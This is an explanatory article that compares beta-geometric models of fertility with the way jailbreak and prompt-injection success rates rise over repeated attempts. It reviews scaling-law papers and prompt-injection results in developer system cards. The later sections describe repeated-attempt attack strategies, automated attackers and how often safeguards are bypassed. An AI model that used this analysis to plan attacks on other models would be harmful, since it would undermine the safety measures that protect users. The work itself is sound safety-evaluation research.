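| 6 | 9% | 26% | 88.4% |
| 12 | 38% | 15% | 97.3% |
| 24 | 92% | 1.5% | 98.9% |

For the first six cycles, this population looks almost uniform. The conception rate per cycle then drops quickly, because nearly all the fertile couples have conceived and the sterile ones are still trying.

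The resistant fraction is hard to estimate from real data because a couple with a 0.5% chance per cycle will usually look just like a sterile couple over two years. For example, in the data from Japan, the density fitted by the plain beta model rose without limit as the chance of conception approached zero. When the researchers added a sterile group to the model for natural conceptions, this peak disappeared and the sterile group took its place. The estimated sterile share was 14% if they stopped counting a couple's cycles at the first fertility consultation or treatment, but 2% if they kept counting and included assisted conceptions. In most of their comparisons, adding a sterile group did not significantly improve the fit.

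van Eekelen, Putter and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of the beta‐geometric model with landmarking for dynamic prediction*, examined the problem with simulated couples, for whom they knew the right answer. They made 30% of 6,000 couples sterile, and in each cycle a couple had a 10% chance of leaving the study. When the researchers fitted a beta-geometric model with a sterile fraction, the calculation failed to settle on an answer in 18% of runs, and in 24% the estimated fraction was below 5%. When no couples left early, the average estimate was 27%, much closer to the truth.

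A wrong estimate of the sterile share may not make forecasts much less accurate over the period a study covers. In the same simulations, the simpler model with no sterile couples gave some of the most accurate average predictions, even though 30% of the couples were sterile. After 26 failed cycles, it overestimated the chance of conceiving in the next year by only 1.5 percentage points. Extrapolating beyond the data is riskier, because the simpler model predicts that every couple will eventually conceive, while the model with a sterile share predicts a ceiling.

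*Estimating limits for natural human embryo mortality* (2016) divides couples into a normally fertile group and a subfertile group whose chance of conceiving is low but not zero. It reanalyses three studies (Wilcox, Zinaman and Wang) that monitored women for a hormone the embryo releases when it starts to implant in the womb. Monitoring this hormone detects pregnancies that end before the woman would notice them.

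| Study | Women | Estimated subfertile share | Chance per cycle, normally fertile | Chance per cycle, subfertile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilcox | 221 | 28.1% | 43.2% | 7.6% |
| Zinaman | 200 | 22.8% | 38.1% | 2.5% |
| Wang | 518 | 6.0% | 46.2% | 4.7% |

Normally fertile women have similar chances of conception in all three studies, but the estimated shares of subfertile women differ. This may be partly because the Wang study excluded women who had ever tried to conceive for a year without success. The estimates are also imprecise. The standard error for the Zinaman study implies a range of roughly 13% to 36%.

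A model with two groups of women fitted all three data sets far better than a model with one, and adding a third group did not improve the fit. The reanalysis treats this as evidence that there were two distinct groups. But it did not test the two-group model against one in which the chance of conception varies continuously from woman to woman, such as a beta distribution, which might fit data on a few hundred women just as well.

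The distinction between the groups mattered for the study's main question, how many embryos die. If researchers average over a whole cohort, the subfertile women lower the average chance of conception, so researchers attribute more failed cycles to embryo death. Using the higher chances for normally fertile women, the reanalysis proposed that 40% to 60% of embryos and fetuses die between fertilisation and birth, compared with widely cited figures of 70% or more.

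### Selection or a real decline?

All these models assume that each couple's chance stays fixed, which waiting times alone cannot confirm. Each couple supplies only one waiting time, so even an enormous study yields only the conditional rate for each cycle. If 1,000 identical couples all had a 17.5% chance in the first cycle, 15.6% in the second, 13.8% in the third and so on down the earlier table, they would produce the same results, cycle by cycle, as the mixture of couples whose chances stay fixed at 30% or 5%.

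*The q-beta-geometric distribution as a model for fecundability* (Kemp, 2001) gives a flexible formula for the conditional rate of conception. The decline in this rate can be derived by assuming either that each couple's chance falls over time, or that each couple's chance is fixed but varies between couples according to a modified beta distribution. A good fit therefore doesn't favour either explanation. Weinberg and Gladen interpreted the decline in their data as a sorting effect rather than an effect of time, but a real decline in each couple's chance could also have produced those data.

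Waiting times can rule out selection alone as the explanation, but not a real decline. If every couple's chance is fixed, selection can lower the conditional rate or leave it level, but not raise it. A sustained rise too large to be due to random variation or misreporting must therefore mean that some couples' chances have gone up. A falling rate is compatible with selection, a real decline, or both. It can occur even if couples get better at timing intercourse, as long as selection outweighs the improvement.

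Separating the explanations requires other information, such as several waiting times from the same couple, although the couple will have aged between pregnancies. Another approach is to ask how fast a couple's chance could plausibly decline. In Sozou and Hartshorne's model of ageing, a couple's chance falls in a straight line over the 12.5 years before they become sterile, losing 8% of its peak value each year. A couple who started at 20% would lose 1.6 percentage points in a year. For women who start trying at 30, the model's average chance falls much further, from 21% in the first cycle to 9% after twelve failures.

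Selection is therefore probably the main reason the chance of conception falls in the first year, at least for younger couples. A year of ageing can make a much larger difference for a woman approaching menopause. Changes in behaviour are harder to rule out, because some couples may have sex less often after months of disappointment.

### Comparing groups in later cycles

Selection also distorts comparisons between groups. Suppose an exposure halves every couple's chance, from 30% and 5% in the earlier example to 15% and 2.5%. In the first cycle, 8.75% of the exposed group conceives, against 17.5% of the unexposed group, a ratio of 0.5. Among couples who have not yet conceived, the ratio of the exposed rate to the unexposed rate rises to 0.71 by the sixth cycle and 0.82 by the twelfth. The exposure's effect therefore appears to weaken, although it still halves every couple's chance.

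The ratio changes because the more fertile couples conceive and leave the unexposed group faster. By the twelfth cycle, they make up only 3% of the couples still trying in the unexposed group, but 18% in the exposed group. In this example, the ratio eventually returns to 0.5, once both groups consist almost entirely of less fertile couples. If couples' chances of conceiving instead follow a beta distribution, the ratio keeps moving towards 1.

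A contraceptive method that is 50% effective halves each user's monthly chance of conceiving. Potter and colleagues' figures imply that, with the Taichung distribution, users would start with half the monthly pregnancy rate of non-users. The ratio of users' rate to non-users' rate would rise to 0.63 among women still not pregnant after twelve months, and to 0.79 after forty-eight months.

Selection can also happen before a study begins. The same researchers considered a contraceptive that is 95% effective. If women start using it as soon as they can conceive after a birth, 17.5% become pregnant within two years. If they start after four years of unprotected sex without a pregnancy, 5.8% do. A new contraceptive may attract many women who last gave birth years ago, and it can look better than an established method simply because its users are less fertile.

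After enough failed cycles, the chance of conceiving in the next cycle can be lower in a more fertile population than in a less fertile one. Sozou and Hartshorne compared two populations in which 5% of couples were sterile, but the remaining couples were more fertile in one than in the other. In the first cycle, 36% of couples in the more fertile population conceived, compared with 29% in the less fertile one. After twelve failures, the chance in the next cycle was 6.0% in the more fertile population and 6.5% in the less fertile one, because sterile couples made up more than half of those left in the first and about a third in the second. The cumulative rate was always higher in the more fertile population.

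Statisticians still disagree about how much this matters in practice. Medical researchers often summarise a treatment's effect with a hazard ratio, the ratio of conditional rates in two groups. The fecundability ratio is the equivalent for menstrual cycles. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argued in an influential criticism that changes in the hazard ratio over time may reflect only selection. Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025) re-examine his argument in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, illustrate the selection problem and others with two breast cancer trials, but acknowledge that some researchers defend the hazard ratio as valid and informative.

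The Danish study *Organic food consumption and fecundability in a preconception cohort study* compares couples at the same cycle by including a separate term for each cycle in its statistical model. This keeps the general decline from being mistaken for an effect of diet, but the remaining couples in two groups will still differ if the more fertile couples have conceived and left one group faster. Two comparisons avoid this problem if the groups were alike at the start. Comparing only the first cycle avoids it because selection hasn't begun, but this discards most of the data. Comparing cumulative rates avoids it by counting every couple who started. In the example of the halved chances, 56% of exposed couples conceive within twelve cycles, compared with 72% of unexposed couples.

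## Do repeated jailbreak attempts follow the same pattern?

Repeated jailbreak attempts largely follow the same pattern. When an attacker makes many separate attempts at a set of goals without learning from the failures, the attacks succeed on the easier goals first, so the chance of success declines among the goals that remain. The chance of conception declines in much the same way among couples still trying to conceive. The evidence for jailbreaks is better in one respect, because testers can keep attacking a goal after the first success and so observe directly how goals differ. Fertility researchers have to infer the differences between couples from a single waiting time for each.

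### Estimating the cumulative rate from stored attempts

Suppose testers make $n$ attempts at each goal, store every result, and want the cumulative rate for some smaller number of attempts $k$. They could look only at the first $k$ attempts at each goal, but this would waste most of the data. Chen and colleagues published a better method in 2021, for tests of models that write computer code. If $c$ of the $n$ attempts at a goal succeeded, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

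$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the stored attempts, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ failures. The fraction is the chance that $k$ stored attempts drawn at random all failed. The cumulative rate is the average of the whole expression over the goals.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker makes 20 attempts at each of ten goals. The attacker succeeds 12 times on the first goal, 4 times on the second, twice on the third, once each on the fourth and fifth, and never on the other five. That makes 20 successes in 200 attempts, a per-attempt rate of 10%. For $k = 5$, we estimate the chance of at least one success in five attempts at each goal. There are 15,504 ways to choose five attempts from 20. For the second goal, 4,368 of these contain only failures, so the estimate is $1 - 4{,}368/15{,}504$, or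 72%. The same calculation gives 99.6% for the first goal, 45% for the third, 25% each for the fourth and fifth, and zero for the rest. The average over all ten goals is 26.6%.

| Attempts | Estimate from stored attempts | Simple formula for each goal, then averaged | Simple formula with the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 26.6% | 25.2% | 41% |
| 10 | 37.2% | 33.5% | 65% |
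| 20 | 50% | 41.5% | 88% |

The right-hand column applies $1-(1-p)^k$ with $p$ at 10% for every goal, as if all the goals were equally hard, so its values are far too high. The column beside it applies the formula to each goal separately, using $c/n$ as the goal's chance of success per attempt. This allows for differences between goals, but the values are too low. A chance estimated from 20 attempts is imprecise, and because the curve flattens as $p$ rises, overestimates of $p$ raise the result less than underestimates lower it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show this bias in simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and use Chen's method instead.

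With 20 stored attempts per goal, Chen's method can estimate the success rate for at most 20 attempts. Estimating it for more attempts requires some assumption about how the chance of success varies between goals.

### Why average failure falls so slowly

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues found that when they made up to 10,000 randomly varied attempts at each harmful request, the cumulative rate for most models followed a power law. In symbols,

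$$-\log(\text{ASR@}k) \approx A\,k^{-s},$$

where $A$ and $s$ are constants for each model. Once the cumulative rate is close to 100%, the left-hand side is nearly equal to the share of goals the attacker has not reached. Under a power law, multiplying the number of attempts by ten always divides this quantity by the same number.

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with $A = 3.64$ and $s = 0.395$. This curve implies a cumulative success rate of 2.6% after one attempt, 55% after 100 and 91% after 10,000. If every request had a 2.6% chance of success on each attempt, the rate would be 93% after 100 attempts and practically 100% after 1,000.

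Schaeffer and colleagues found this puzzling. For any single goal with a fixed chance $p$ of success per attempt, the failure probability $(1-p)^k$ falls exponentially, shrinking by the same factor with each extra attempt. That is much faster than a power law, yet the average over the goals fell only as a power law.

One proposed explanation is that, after many attempts, the average failure rate depends mostly on a small share of goals with a tiny chance of success per attempt, just as it depends mostly on the least fertile couples after many cycles. If there are enough of these goals, the average falls slowly, even though the failure rate for each goal falls exponentially.

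Their theorem makes "enough" precise. Let $f(p)$ be the density of the single-attempt chances across goals, and suppose that near zero it behaves like $C\,p^{s-1}$ for some constant $C$. For small $p$, $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-kp}$, so when $k$ is large the average failure rate is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp \;\approx\; \int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\,C\,p^{s-1}\,dp \;=\; C\,\Gamma(s)\,k^{-s}.$$

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, average failure follows a power law only if the density has this shape near zero. The exponent $s$ therefore depends only on the hardest goals. The beta distribution has this shape, with $s = a$, so the share of couples still waiting in the beta-geometric model falls roughly as $N^{-a}$.

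In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) derive the same law for repeated attempts at coding, mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. They infer that a problem a model has already failed several times is probably hard, which is the same reasoning Sozou and Hartshorne apply to couples. They prove that a model with a fixed total number of attempts solves more problems by trying each unsolved problem once per round than by retrying one problem until it is solved.

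To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the failure rate for each of 128 mathematics problems and 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Each curve fell exponentially, as they expected. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chen's method produces a nearly exponential curve for any goal, whether or not the chance of success stayed fixed. The method uses only the number of successes and attempts.

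Schaeffer and colleagues concede that "independent attempts" does not quite describe the jailbreak data, because Hughes's team made attempts in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success or after 10,000 attempts.

The distribution of chances is better evidence. For most of the models, it had the kind of tail near zero that the theorem requires. The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Its failure rate fell faster than any power law, and its distribution had no such tail, because the attack eventually succeeded on every request. The theory therefore accounts for this exception as well as the other models.

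### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), Feng, Liu and colleagues used the differences between goals to forecast cumulative success rates. They tested 159 HarmBench requests in 12 settings, one for each combination of three attacks, two target models and two automated judges. One attack relies on random variation. In the other two, ADV-LLM and Jailbreak-R1, trained models write the attacks. The targets were OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither of which was among the strongest models when the paper appeared in January 2026.

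In every setting the researchers made 10,000 attempts at each request, so they had a very accurate figure for the cumulative rate at 1,000. They then drew 100 of those attempts per request at random and tried to forecast the rate from these alone. First they counted the successes for each request and found the beta distribution that made the counts most likely. Then they took the share of requests still unreached after $n = 100$ attempts and shrank it according to the fitted value of $a$:

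$$1-\text{ASR@}N \;\approx\; (1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}.$$

The forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The simple formula, applied to each request separately as in the third column of the ten-goal table, was off by 12.04 points.

The second figure is easy to beat. If a request succeeds once in 100 attempts, its estimated chance of success is 1% per attempt, and the simple formula then makes success within 1,000 attempts practically certain. If a request never succeeds, its estimated chance is zero. The simple forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore almost exactly the share of requests that succeeded within the first 100. Its error is roughly the share that first succeed between the hundredth attempt and the thousandth, which any sensible forecast would try to allow for.

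An average error below two percentage points is impressive for a tenfold extrapolation. When the random-variation attack was used on GPT-4.1-mini, about 23% of requests had not succeeded after 100 attempts, according to one judge. Feng and colleagues forecast that 10.6% would still not have succeeded after 1,000 attempts, and the true figure was 7.4%. Their forecasts underestimated the attacks' success in nine of the 12 settings, by as much as six points. In a safety test, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

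The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on 95% of the requests. Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to estimate this number in three settings. Their estimates were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

They also found that an attack with a higher success rate on a single attempt can fall behind over many attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM did better than the random-variation attack at one attempt, but the random-variation attack was ahead by 15 attempts. The per-attempt success rates estimated from the fitted distributions were about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for the random-variation attack. After 1,000 attempts, ADV-LLM had succeeded on 75% of the requests and the random-variation attack on 93%.

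ADV-LLM succeeded often on some requests and almost never on many others, so repeating it added relatively little. Its fitted $a$ was 0.16, which means that ten times as many attempts reduce the unreached share by less than a third. For the random-variation attack $a$ was 0.37, and the same increase cuts the share by more than half. (Feng and colleagues write in one passage that a small $a$ makes risk grow quickly, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

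### Goals compared with couples

Feng and colleagues average the failure probability $(1-p)^N$ over a beta distribution, as the beta-geometric model does. Their formula for the share of goals still unreached after $N$ attempts is therefore identical to $S(N)$, the share of couples still waiting after $N$ cycles, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in place of $a$ and $b$. They also describe an extension in which some requests are unbreakable, for instance because a filter always blocks them. This is the fertility researchers' model with a sterile share, and it has the same ceiling on cumulative success.

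Neither Feng and colleagues nor Schaeffer and colleagues cite fertility research. Feng and colleagues chose the beta distribution because it is easy to update after each success or failure. The same property is why each failed cycle adds 1 to $b$ in the model for couples.

Because the statistical models are identical, their fitted values are directly comparable. The figures for goals below are for GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge.

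| Cases | $a$ | $b$ | Average chance at first try | Average chance after 12 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taichung couples | 3.48 | 17.89 | 16.3% | 10.4% |
| Japanese couples | 0.94 | 6.22 | 13.1% | 4.9% |
| Goals, Jailbreak-R1 | 0.99 | 3.94 | 20.1% | 5.8% |
| Goals, random variation | 0.37 | 2.14 | 14.7% | 2.5% |
| Goals, ADV-LLM | 0.16 | 0.44 | 26.7% | 1.3% |

The goals attacked with Jailbreak-R1 show a pattern fairly similar to that of the Japanese couples. For the other two attacks, the per-attempt chance of success falls much more steeply because the goals differ more. Across all 12 settings, $a$ ranged from 0.15 to 1.44 and was below 1 in ten of them, whereas even the Japanese estimate was close to 1.

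Selection is also a more certain explanation for the decline here than in fertility research. Feng and colleagues' attacks didn't learn from failure, and each attempt was a new sample from the same attacker, model and judge, so nothing in the test corresponds to ageing or changed habits in couples.

The beta distribution is only an approximation. In Feng and colleagues' statistical checks, nine of the 12 settings were compatible with it, one was borderline and two were incompatible. The forecasts for the two incompatible settings were still off by only 0.5 and 2.3 points. The largest error, six points, was in the borderline setting.

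The model fit less well in *Depth, Not Breadth*, a 2026 study of a different attack. The researchers allowed for a share of goals on which the attack could never succeed, but the fitted curve still did not match the measured success rate at 100 attempts. The attack succeeded almost every time on some goals and rarely on many others. The researchers therefore declined to forecast beyond 100 attempts. Their fitting method was cruder than the one Feng and colleagues used, which may partly explain the poor fit.

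### When the power law fails

A power law needs goals with chances arbitrarily close to zero. If even the hardest goal has some minimum chance $p_{\min}$, failure must eventually fall exponentially. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, combine the two cases in one formula. For large $k$, the share of goals unreached is proportional to

$$k^{-\nu}\,(1-p_{\min})^k,$$

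where $\nu$ depends on how many goals lie close to the minimum. When $p_{\min}$ is zero, only the power law remains. In their experiments, failure followed a power law when the attack was weak or absent. Under stronger attacks, it fell much faster for the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while a more capable GPT model stayed close to a power law. They conclude that a strong enough attack leaves no request almost perfectly safe.

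Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, offers a less interesting explanation for an exponential fall in the average failure rate. Every test has a limited number of goals, and one is the hardest. Once the attacker has almost certainly reached all the others, the average depends on that one goal, and the failure rate for a single goal always falls exponentially with repeated attempts.

Biroli tested this on 400 harmful requests, with 10,000 attempts at each. Random subsets all followed the same curve at first, and each turned exponential once its hardest request dominated the results. This happened later in larger subsets. Each explanation could hold for some models and attacks, but an exponential turn in a test with a few hundred requests doesn't show that the model has no nearly safe requests. Testers can check by adding requests and seeing whether the turn comes later.

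Biroli also disputes that the earlier part of the curve is a power law. A power law has a constant exponent, but here the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the chances of success follow a bell curve, explains this rise because it has fewer extremely hard goals than a beta distribution.

Biroli's log-normal model was fitted to up to 100 variations of each request. It predicted the share of requests not yet jailbroken after up to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2. Feng and colleagues' beta model was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9 on the two AI models tested.

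This makes the log-normal model better for forecasting very large numbers of attempts, but its practical advantage is limited. On one of the tested models, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and diverged only when the unreached share was below 0.1%, which is too small to matter for most published success rates. Biroli also fitted the log-normal model to 300 responses for each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 responses per request, which is three times as many as in the test it was used to predict.

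A judge that wrongly records successes can also make the curve exponential, because its errors give every request a minimum chance of a recorded success, however safe the model is. On one model in Biroli's data, human reviewers agreed with only 14% of the successes recorded by the main judge. When Biroli repeated the analysis with a stricter judge, the forecasts stayed accurate, but up to 43 of the 400 requests had no recorded success.

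### Which goals, and how different the attempts are

Feng and colleagues stress that their fitted values depend on the chosen requests, attack, model and judge, and are not constants of the model. The average error rose from 1.7 to 2.1 points when they used only 80 of their 159 requests, and to 2.9 when they used 40. This is reassuring about sample size, but the smaller sets came from the same collection, so it does not show that a forecast would work for a different kind of request.

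The power law may partly result from the choice of goals. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that people who design test collections deliberately include a range of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to data with a neat pattern.

Leaving out hard goals greatly raises the measured success rates. If the testers in the ten-goal example dropped the five goals they never reached, the per-attempt rate would double to 20%, and the cumulative rate at 20 attempts would rise from 50% to 100%. In a real case from Biroli, leaving out the requests with too few successes to analyse individually would have roughly doubled the estimated chance of success for a typical request on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from about 6% to 13%. Fertility studies have the same bias when they recruit only pregnant women.

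The forecasts also assume that attempts are independent. Suppose half of an attacker's many variations of a request always work and the other half never do, so the per-attempt success rate is 50%. Trying ten randomly chosen variations would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time, but trying one randomly chosen variation ten times would succeed only 50% of the time. Real variations differ less in how often they work, but the number of attempts is still a poor predictor of success if many are near-copies. The forecasts also don't apply to an attacker who adapts each attempt to the results of earlier ones.

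Even with the right goals and independent attempts, testers cannot use extrapolation to distinguish a tiny chance of success from zero. For example, a test might have 100 goals, 20 of which have a 0.01% chance of success per attempt. If testers make 100 attempts at each goal, there is an 82% chance that they will see no success on any of those 20. Their results would then be the same as if the 20 goals were impossible. Yet an attacker who made 10,000 attempts at each would reach about 13 of them. If the attacker also reached the other 80 goals, the cumulative success rate would be about 93%, rather than the 80% it would be if the 20 were impossible.

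*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) found that concentrating a fixed budget of attempts on the hard goals gave more accurate forecasts than dividing it equally among all goals. But some uncertainty always remains, because $n$ failures in a row are compatible with any chance of success per attempt up to about $3/n$. After 1,000 failures, a goal could still have a 0.3% chance per attempt, which would give an attacker an even chance of reaching it within about 230 more attempts.

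## How do AI developers and outside testers report the two rates?

Anthropic publishes both rates for most of its prompt-injection tests in its system cards, the documents in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. With both rates, a reader can see how often attacks succeed and whether the successes are spread across many goals or only a few. Comparing one card with another is much harder because, between November 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic changed its main benchmark, the number of attempts, the attacker and, for some requests, the model that answers.

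### Claude Opus 4.5 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts

The security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with prompt injections in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single "very strong" attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. The table compares these results with predictions from three models used in fertility research. The predictions were calculated from the published rates and are not results from Gray Swan or Anthropic.

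| Attempts | Reported | Same chance in every case | Beta-geometric model | 37% of cases resistant, 7.5% chance in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 33.6% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 85% | 63% |

If every case had a 4.7% chance per attempt, attackers would have succeeded in almost all of them within 100 attempts. The actual rate was far lower, so either the cases differed or many of the attempts were too alike to count as independent. A beta-geometric model can match the first two rates (with $a$ about 1.15 and $b$ about 23.3), but it then predicts a success rate of 85% after 100 attempts. The predictions in the last column, which are based on the assumption that attacks never succeed in 37% of cases, are close to all three rates.

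This doesn't prove that 37% of the cases were immune. The model has two adjustable numbers and only three rates to match, so other mixtures would fit as well. For example, the supposedly immune cases might have a tiny chance of success that 100 attempts would rarely reveal. If testers drew the attempts from a fixed stock of attacks, the 37% may be cases in which none of those attacks works but a newly written one might.

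### A new benchmark with fewer attempts

Anthropic's system cards used to report results on Agent Red Teaming, a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, says the company dropped the benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so it could no longer distinguish one model from the next.

Its replacement is the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several AI developers. Participants in a red-teaming competition looked for attacks in 28 scenarios. An attack succeeded if, for example, the agent leaked private data or made an unintended payment. The final benchmark has 1,130 of these attacks, chosen because they worked well across different models. An attempt is one run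 with one of these attacks, and nobody rewrites an attack after it fails.

Anthropic now reports success rates for 1, 10 and 15 attempts because the new benchmark provides more information at low attempt counts. The benchmark also has only about 40 attacks per scenario, so a test with 100 attempts would have to repeat some.

The table includes results from July and from a revised version of the benchmark in September. The last column is again calculated by applying $1-(1-p)^{15}$ to the rate for one attempt.

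| Model | Version | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | Prediction for 15 if every case had the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

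All six predictions are too high, as one would expect if some scenarios are harder than others. Rounding could explain the difference only for Fable 5.1, whose 0.1% might be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%. Even if the true rate for Opus 5 in July was only 0.15%, a constant chance would give 2.2% after 15 attempts.

The ratio between two models' attack success rates also depends on the number of attempts. Anthropic reports that attacks on GPT 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, were ten times as likely to succeed within 15 attempts as attacks on Opus 5. For a single attempt, the ratio is about 15, but because of rounding it could be anywhere from 12 to 21.

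It would be wrong to read the fall from 4.7% for Opus 4.5 to 0.2% for Opus 5 as a 24-fold improvement, because the two models faced different attacks in different scenarios. The cumulative rates are even less comparable, since one allows 100 attempts and the other 15. Extrapolation doesn't solve this. Three models that start from 0.2% for Opus 5 give very different predictions for 100 attempts:

- about 18% if every case has the same chance
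- about 5% under a beta-geometric model that also matches the 2.0% after 15 attempts
- about 3% under a model with a resistant fraction that matches the same two rates.

Rounding alone could more than double the last of these predictions, so a test that stops at 15 attempts is weak evidence of an attacker's chance of success over 100 attempts.

### One model with two scores

Opus 5 appears twice in the table, and its cumulative rate in September was more than double its rate in July, although the model had not become weaker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses a larger version of the benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and leaves out models that participants had targeted in the competitions. Attackers tailor their attacks to the model they are targeting, so targeted models usually do worse on those attacks than other models.

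On the September benchmark, which was run on both models, the rate fell by almost four-fifths, from 4.8% for Opus 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Comparing the latest figure from each model's card, 2.0% for Opus 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1, could suggest that the newer model had only halved the risk. Developers can prevent this mistake by retesting older models whenever they change a benchmark, as Anthropic did here.

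The card reports only five successes for Fable 5.1 in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. If every run had that chance of success, the cumulative rate would be 0.7% after ten attempts and 1.0% after 15, the same as the published rates. But five successes are too few to show whether the success rate differs between scenarios. They are also compatible with a true per-attempt rate from about 0.02% to 0.16%, even before accounting for correlation between runs in the same scenario.

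The same card shows that there can be more than one per-attempt rate. Fable 5 has a rate of 0.6% for one attempt, but attacks succeeded in more than 1.1% of its runs. A likely explanation is that the published rate weights every scenario equally, while the share of runs gives more weight to scenarios with more attacks. A few vulnerable scenarios with many attacks would then raise the share of runs more than the published rate.

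Anthropic has released two more models since then. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, describes the model's results as similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it reports. The November card for Fable 5.2 again has a section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists among the topics of his review.

### What the 31.5% browser figure means

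The most widely quoted number from these cards is probably 31.5%, the per-attempt success rate for attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser. The technology news site VentureBeat reported it under a headline about an agent hijacked 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. Anthropic ran attacks by professional red-teamers in 129 environments, with ten attempts in each. At least one attempt succeeded in 63% of the environments.

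The July card repeats this result alongside results for newer models. All the models below used extended thinking, in which a model reasons in writing before it acts, and had no additional safeguards. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Environments with at least one success | Success rate within those environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 (63%) | 50% |
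| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 (55%) | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 (9%) | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 (7%) | 13% |

Attackers' success against Opus 4.8 varied widely across the 129 environments. If every attempt had had a 31.5% chance of working, ten attempts per environment would have produced at least one success in about 126 of them. Attackers succeeded in only 81. In those 81, half of all attempts worked, while all ten attempts failed in each of the other 48.

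The design of the test may have added to this contrast. In the September card, Anthropic explains that testers took attacks from earlier tests on Claude Opus 4.7 and applied them to the newer models. The ten attempts in an environment were therefore probably repeats of similar or identical attacks, and someone who wrote ten different ones might succeed in more environments.

The results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 show why both columns are useful. Attacks succeeded in a similar number of environments, 11 for Opus 5 and 9 for Sonnet 5, but the per-attempt rate was four times as high for Opus 5. That difference is large for a user who meets a malicious page once, but small for an attacker who can try ten times.

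None of these rates describes the product as customers use it. The browser agent, Claude Cowork, always runs prompt-injection probes, which inspect what the model reads and flag hidden instructions. Its strongest setting, auto mode, adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. In auto mode, the attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded once in 1,290 attempts.

No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode, which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported as a success rate of zero across 129 scenarios. That rate is correct for the protected product, but attacks on the model alone succeeded in 11 of the scenarios.

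In September, Anthropic cut the browser test to 110 environments, and the per-attempt rate for Opus 5 without safeguards fell from 3.7% to 2.1%. As with the IPI benchmark, part or all of this drop may come from the change to the test.

### Two hundred attempts at each scenario

Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, to test its models when they write code or control a computer through its screen. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against older Claude models and runs it unchanged against new ones, making 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test, because real attackers rarely know the target so well and risk detection if they try too often.

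Making many attempts gives a good estimate of the chance of success in each scenario, but there are only 40 scenarios for coding and 14 for computer use. One extra vulnerable scenario in the computer-use test therefore adds seven percentage points to the cumulative rate. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a computer-use test succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt, and that the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. The last two figures match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the safeguards prevented any breach in three more scenarios through 200 attempts.

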